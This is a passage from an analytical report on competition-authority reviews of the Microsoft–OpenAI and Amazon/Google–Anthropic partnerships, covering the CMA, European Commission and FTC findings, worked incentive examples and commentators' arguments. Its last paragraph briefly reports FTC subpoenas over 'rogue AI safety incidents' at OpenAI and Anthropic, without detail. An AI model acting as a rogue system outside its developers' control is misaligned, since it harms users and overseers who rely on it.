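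That fit the problem better, because a contract can shut rivals out whether or not one party controls the other. But the Commission does not appear to have announced either a formal case or a decision to drop the matter. Microsoft and OpenAI have since removed most of the exclusivity themselves.

### Innovation theories the authorities could have tested

The facts the authorities gathered suggest some innovation theories of harm, but these are inferences, not conclusions the CMA or the Commission reached.

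Partial ownership changes the incentives in the earlier example, where lab B's project costs 30 and has a 50% chance of earning 100, of which 60 would come from lab A's customers. Suppose A owns 20% of B's profits. If B still decides for itself, it goes ahead as before. If A could decide for B, it would stop the project, because its share of B's expected profit (20% of 20, or 4) is less than the 30 it expects to lose from its own sales. It would stop even a free project, because its share would then be worth only 10. A company that owned all of both labs would go ahead at any cost below 20. An investor with a small stake and real control can therefore have more reason to hold a lab back than a full owner would.

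The CMA recorded that OpenAI decided which models to develop and what research to pursue. This counts against any theory that Microsoft was holding back OpenAI's work.

Foreclosure is more plausible. The CMA had worried that Microsoft might restrict access to OpenAI's models for rival cloud companies and makers of office software. Those rivals might then develop fewer or worse AI products. The CMA also worried about OpenAI's role as a customer. If one of the largest buyers of AI computing had to buy from Microsoft, other suppliers would have had less reason to invest in new chips and data centres. An authority would have had to weigh these risks against the research that Microsoft's money and computers made possible.

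With Google and Anthropic, the natural theory is the loss of rivalry between Gemini and Claude. A stake can weaken the investor's own incentive to innovate even if it gives the investor no influence. Suppose A, the investor, has the project on the same terms and would take 60 in profits from B. A's 20% share of B's profits would reduce its prize by 12 and its expected gain from 50 to 44, still well above the cost of 30. Only projects costing between 44 and 50 would be lost, so the theory would require either a large stake or evidence that Google had cut back.

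Amazon's investment could have discouraged another company from bidding for Anthropic and using its models to challenge Amazon's cloud business. The CMA's summary of its decision, *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, describes a term requiring Anthropic to notify Amazon first of any potential change of control, so that Amazon could make a counteroffer. A theory that Amazon was keeping Claude from rival clouds would have been weak, because Anthropic was also selling Claude through Google.

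### How the partnerships have changed

Microsoft's hold on OpenAI has loosened further since the CMA's decision. When OpenAI's for-profit business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it. In April 2026 the companies ended Microsoft's exclusive licence. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence until 2032, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud company. Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner, and new products normally appear on its cloud first.

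OpenAI also still pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). The payments run until 2030 and are capped in total, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*.

The pressure to change came at least partly from Amazon. Amazon promised in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI in turn committed to spend another $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over eight years, the site index.vn reports. Microsoft had considered suing both companies over their cloud agreement, according to a Financial Times report cited by Quartz (2026). The Amazon deal also included some exclusivity, making Amazon the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses.

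Amazon announced another $4 billion for Anthropic in November 2024, two months after the CMA closed its review. It is now an investor in two competing labs, so it gains less when one wins customers from the other. Investing in both doesn't give Amazon control of either lab's research, but the CMA did not consider this relationship in 2024.

### The dispute over influence short of control

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that "clever lawyering" keeps such deals outside merger rules. A company can take a share of profits instead of ordinary shares, hire a team instead of buying its employer, or rely on time limits. Before the CMA's decision on OpenAI, AI Now summarised Microsoft's defence as a claim that a much larger investment changed nothing because the authority had already found material influence years earlier.

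That is close to how the case ended, and AI Now is right that the rule leaves a gap, since the time limit for reviewing an early investment can pass before the start-up matters. It's less clear that the companies planned this. Microsoft could hardly have known in 2019 how useful the time limit would become, and Anthropic's choice to spread its business among several suppliers kept it independent as well as outside merger control.

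AI Now also wants authorities to adopt a broader theory of harm, in which large companies combine chips, computing, data and money to occupy new markets before anyone else can. But the same combination can be a synergy that makes research more productive, and an authority would still need evidence to tell the two apart.

Foxglove, a British campaign group, made a more political complaint. In January 2025 the UK government, which wanted regulators to do more for economic growth, replaced the CMA's chair with an interim chair who had once headed Amazon UK. Foxglove's Rosa Curling pointed out that the Microsoft–OpenAI decision followed within weeks, according to the BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe*. The timing is awkward for the CMA, but the new computing terms from the same month are another explanation for it. The CMA had also closed both Anthropic reviews before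 the chair changed.

The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group generally sceptical of intervention, told the CMA in 2024 that minority investments help start-ups raise money and reach more customers. It argued that discouraging them could protect the leading AI companies from competition. Amazon made the same point about Anthropic, and Vestager said that the Commission generally considered such partnerships good for competition.

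This argument is strong for the Anthropic deals, where two large companies funded the same lab and neither had exclusive rights to its models. It is weaker for OpenAI, which ICLE's comments did not cover. Microsoft's investment came with years of exclusivity, and an authority could have asked whether OpenAI needed to accept that to get the funding. ICLE also relied on the fact that Amazon had no majority or board seat, but the UK test can be met without either.

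Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic rank high on the research group Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. This is good evidence that the investors were not trying to hold back the labs they funded.

But this evidence can't show what would have happened without the deals. OpenAI and Anthropic might have found the money elsewhere, perhaps on terms that let them move faster, or they might have fallen behind. Their success is also consistent with part of AI Now's complaint, that a lab can reach the top only with a large cloud company behind it. And the index ranks only existing models, so it can't show whether other companies abandoned projects because they couldn't get OpenAI's models on their preferred cloud while Microsoft's exclusivity lasted.

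## The FTC's study of the cloud companies' AI partnerships

The UK and EU reviews of these partnerships ended over whether there was a merger to review. The FTC did not have to settle that question first, because Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer questions about their business without accusing them of anything. In January 2024 the FTC sent orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet. It asked for their contracts, their reasons for the deals, and internal documents on influence, exclusivity and competition.

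The companies supplied information through September 2024, and the FTC published its technology staff's findings the following January in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The staff did not judge whether anyone had broken the law or whether the partnerships had harmed competition. They wrote that they would have needed evidence from other companies in the market to do so.

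### What the contracts required

By then Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. Much of this money was due to return to the cloud companies as spending on their services. Anthropic had reportedly committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion on Google's, which is more than Google had invested. Press reports described OpenAI's commitment to Microsoft only as "billions".

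The staff called this "circular spending" and thought it might reduce the investors' risk. One cloud company wrote that it could rent the equipment to others or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

The terms varied, and the staff often withheld which partnership a term came from to protect the companies' secrets.

| Term | Where the staff found it |
|---|---|
| Equity or a right to profits | All three partnerships, in different forms |
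| Share of the lab's revenue | All three, according to press reports; documents confirmed more than one |
| Commitment to buy the investor's cloud services | All three, in different amounts |
| Exclusive use of the investor's cloud | Publicly announced for Microsoft–OpenAI |
| Right to consult with or advise the lab | At least one |
| Access to core model technology | More than one, with rights to test or sell it in certain cases |
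| Exchange of engineers | At least one |

"At least one" is a minimum. The CMA found consultation rights in both of Anthropic's partnerships.

At least one contract effectively barred the lab from releasing a new model through its own API before the model was on the investor's cloud, and from offering its direct customers a substantially better model than the one on the cloud. This gives the cloud's customers the latest technology, but it could also directly affect innovation by delaying a release if the cloud version takes longer to prepare.

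The staff then listed three "areas to watch": access to computing and talent, the cost of switching clouds, and access to sensitive information.

### Computing and talent for other labs

A lab that can't get enough chips has to train smaller models or train them later. The cloud companies sell computing to labs that compete with the ones they have invested in, so they might gain by turning those rivals away.

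Suppose a cloud company owns 20% of lab B and earns 10 from renting chips to lab C. If refusing C would raise B's profits by 30, the cloud company would gain 6 through its stake but lose the 10, so it would keep supplying C. In a shortage, however, it might be able to rent the same chips to a bank and earn 9. Refusing C would then cost it only 1, less than the 6 it would gain through its stake.

The staff documented the shortage well. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of computing. According to another internal document, a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of the chips, which was causing hoarding. Microsoft and Amazon acknowledged in 2024 that they were short of AI capacity.

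The FTC staff inferred that a cloud company might have a reason to refuse computing to a lab to protect its partner, but they reported no case of this happening. In a shortage, some customers go without even if the supplier treats them all alike. To prove harm, an authority would need records showing that a cloud company turned away its partner's rivals while serving similar customers that did not compete with the partner. It would also have to ask those rivals whether they found computing elsewhere and, if not, what research they gave up.

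The staff had less evidence on talent. One company wrote that only a few groups in the world understood how to train a large language model by a particular method. But an engineer on loan to a partner has not left the market, and the staff said it was an open question whether the partnerships would concentrate talent in fewer firms. Their clearest examples were the hirings from Inflection, Adept and Character.AI, which were separate from the partnerships. To make the case against the partnerships, an authority would need to find labs that had dropped projects because the partnerships kept them from hiring researchers.

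### The cost of leaving a cloud

A lab that has promised to spend billions with one cloud provider may stay with it after another becomes cheaper or faster. The lab then gets less computing for its money and can do less research, and its provider has less reason to improve.

The staff documented several ties of this kind. Anthropic's 2023 contract reportedly required it to spend the $4 billion with Amazon over five years. Amazon and Google rent out their own AI chips only through their own clouds, and Amazon's software for programming its chips does not work with other companies' chips. To switch clouds, a lab that relies on those chips would have to rewrite some of its code as well as move its data.

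One of the staff's examples is weak. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move to Microsoft's cloud, and the staff inferred from a public code change labelled "move to azure" that the move was still under way 17 months later. The code belonged to GPT-2, by then an old model, so OpenAI may just have been late to update it.

Spending commitments alone do not tie a lab to one supplier, since Anthropic made them to both Amazon and Google. They can help research, because a cloud company is more willing to build data centres for a lab that has promised to use them. Exclusivity ties a lab more closely, but the effects the CMA found at OpenAI were on sales, not research.

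The FTC staff inferred that such terms could keep a lab from switching, but did not identify any research that had suffered. Good evidence would show that a lab turned down a better offer because of its contract, and delayed or cut back a training run as a result. An authority would also have to ask whether the investor would have provided the money without the restriction.

### What investors learn from their partners

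All three cloud companies build their own models. If an investor can see how its partner lab trains models and which ones sell, it can copy what works. The lab then earns less from each discovery and has less reason to pay for the next. In the earlier example, copying cut lab B's prize from 100 to 50, which was enough to stop the project.

In the documents, one cloud company described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. At least one planned to train its models on its partner's outputs, and one saw weekly figures on its partner's revenue. One of the five companies wrote of the risk that cloud companies would be "cloning" their partners' research.

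According to a post by FTC staff, a Vanderbilt law professor warned at an earlier FTC event that large cloud companies could build others' ideas into their own products, and that this could mean "less innovation in the model or application layers".

The FTC's staff showed that investors had access to valuable information, and that some meant to use it. They did not report that any lab had done less research as a result. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to share the information and received billions of dollars in return. Sharing can also strengthen competition if it helps Amazon or Microsoft build good models sooner. To prove harm, an authority would need evidence that a lab had held back or dropped research because it feared the investor would copy it, and that this loss outweighed the benefit of the investor's own models.

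The argument may be stronger for developers outside the partnerships. The cloud companies also sell those developers' models, and at least one used data on how customers split their use between its own models and others' in making business decisions. Microsoft's catalogue had nearly 1,700 models in 2024, and many of their developers may have received only a place to sell in exchange for that data.

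### The commissioners' objection

Commissioner Andrew Ferguson voted to publish the report because he thought Congress and the public deserved to know how the partnerships worked (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). But he objected to the section on the three areas to watch, and told readers to skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism". He thought a study that took less than a year and covered only three partnerships could not support broad conclusions, even about those three.

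Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined this statement and wrote her own, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2025). In it, she dissented from that section but valued the report's detail on how the deals worked. She suggested looking next at whether such agreements could restrict free speech in consumer products.

Ferguson was right that the study could not establish harm, as the staff themselves had said. But readers who skip the section will miss some of the best evidence, including the document about start-ups that could not get computing power. Ferguson also had his own theory of harm. He warned against rushing to regulate AI, but wanted the FTC to ensure that large incumbents "do not control AI innovators" as a way to blunt competitive threats. The FTC could not act on that concern without some informed guesses about where the threats might come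 from.

### The case for the partnerships

In *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, Barnett (2026) goes further and sees little basis for any antitrust intervention at this stage. Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, describes the partnerships as an efficient division of labour in which labs specialise in research and cloud companies supply the money and computing. Barnett argues that building a leading model was too expensive and risky for ordinary venture capital, so without Microsoft, OpenAI might still be a little-known start-up. On this view, if authorities discouraged such deals, model development would move inside the few companies that can pay for it themselves.

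Barnett accepts that a large company can harm competition by cutting off rivals that are at least as efficient. But he thinks this is unlikely when both partners can deal with others. OpenAI, for example, licensed its chatbot to Apple and has bought computing from CoreWeave and Google. Its partner Microsoft invested in Mistral and Inflection, which competed with OpenAI.

This describes Anthropic's partnerships well, but it applies to OpenAI's mostly after January 2025. OpenAI's later freedom is weak evidence about the effects of Microsoft's exclusivity before then.

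Barnett also argues that critics must show how a lab like OpenAI could have reached the market about as quickly in some other way. Anthropic is one possible example, since it raised billions of dollars from two cloud companies without giving either exclusivity. But most of that money came after ChatGPT had shown how valuable these models could be, so OpenAI may not have had the same choice in 2019.

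In *A Framework for Assessing the Competitiveness of AI Partnerships*, published in the Network Law Review, legal scholar Thibault Schrepel proposes a way to tell helpful partnerships from harmful ones. The test, which Schrepel developed with Sandy Pentland, rests on "increasing returns", where an extra investment produces more than the average one. Schrepel expects a partnership to help competition if it improves the model itself, for example by giving the lab unique data or attracting developers who build applications for the model. Schrepel thinks harm is more likely when a partnership adds only reputation or distribution, because the model then reaches more people without getting much better.

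One partnership can both improve a lab's models and distribute them. The FTC staff found that at least one lab had sought training data from its investor's products, which could improve the lab's models. They also found investors building labs' models into their own software, which is largely distribution. The test is therefore more useful for judging particular terms of a deal than the deal as a whole.

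It may also judge distribution too harshly. A small lab with a good model may need access to a large company's customers to challenge the leader. Exclusive data can improve one lab's model while denying other labs the same data.

### What US agencies have done since

No US agency appears to have challenged any of the three partnerships as a merger. US merger law does not require a change of control, so the lack of one, which stopped the European Commission, might not have stopped the FTC. But to win in court, the FTC would have needed evidence that it did not collect in its study.

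The FTC has instead pursued a wider investigation of Microsoft, which it opened near the end of the Biden administration. Nylen, Sisco and Bass (2025), in *Trump’s FTC moves ahead with broad Microsoft antitrust probe*, reported that the investigation continued after Ferguson became chairman. In late 2024 the agency demanded information from as far back as 2016, and about a third of its questions concerned AI. It was looking into whether Microsoft had cancelled some of its own AI work after investing in OpenAI, and whether the companies had structured their deal as a partnership to avoid a merger investigation.

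The question about cancelled work is close to the standard innovation theory, in which a merged firm drops one of two competing projects. The 2025 staff report contains similar evidence, although the staff did not include it among their areas to watch. Executives at one unnamed cloud company agreed that paying for generative AI twice made no sense given the company's investment in its partner.

A company's decision to cancel its own AI projects after investing in an AI lab can be harmless. As Nylen and colleagues reported, Microsoft had scattered its AI projects across several divisions, and they were not producing the results its chief executive, Satya Nadella, wanted. If Microsoft cancelled projects that were going to fail anyway, customers lost little. An authority would need to know what Microsoft expected from those projects before it invested, and why it stopped them. Microsoft continued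 to release its own smaller models, so it had not given up model research altogether.

The investigation was still open in February 2026. According to Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026), the FTC had recently sent demands to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors but had made no final decisions. It mainly asked whether Microsoft made its software harder to use on rival clouds, and how Microsoft bundled AI and security products with Windows and Office. In a case about those practices, the FTC would not need to show that the OpenAI partnership had reduced research.

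The Justice Department came closer to undoing one of the partnerships when, in its case over Google's search monopoly, it asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI developers, including Anthropic. As Barnett notes, the department dropped that request in March 2025 and asked instead for notice of Google's AI investments, even those too small for ordinary merger reporting.

More recently, the FTC has turned to the labs themselves. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that the agency would investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026), the agency subpoenaed both companies in October for records on AI safety incidents. These inquiries concern consumer protection and safety, not the labs' ties to their investors.
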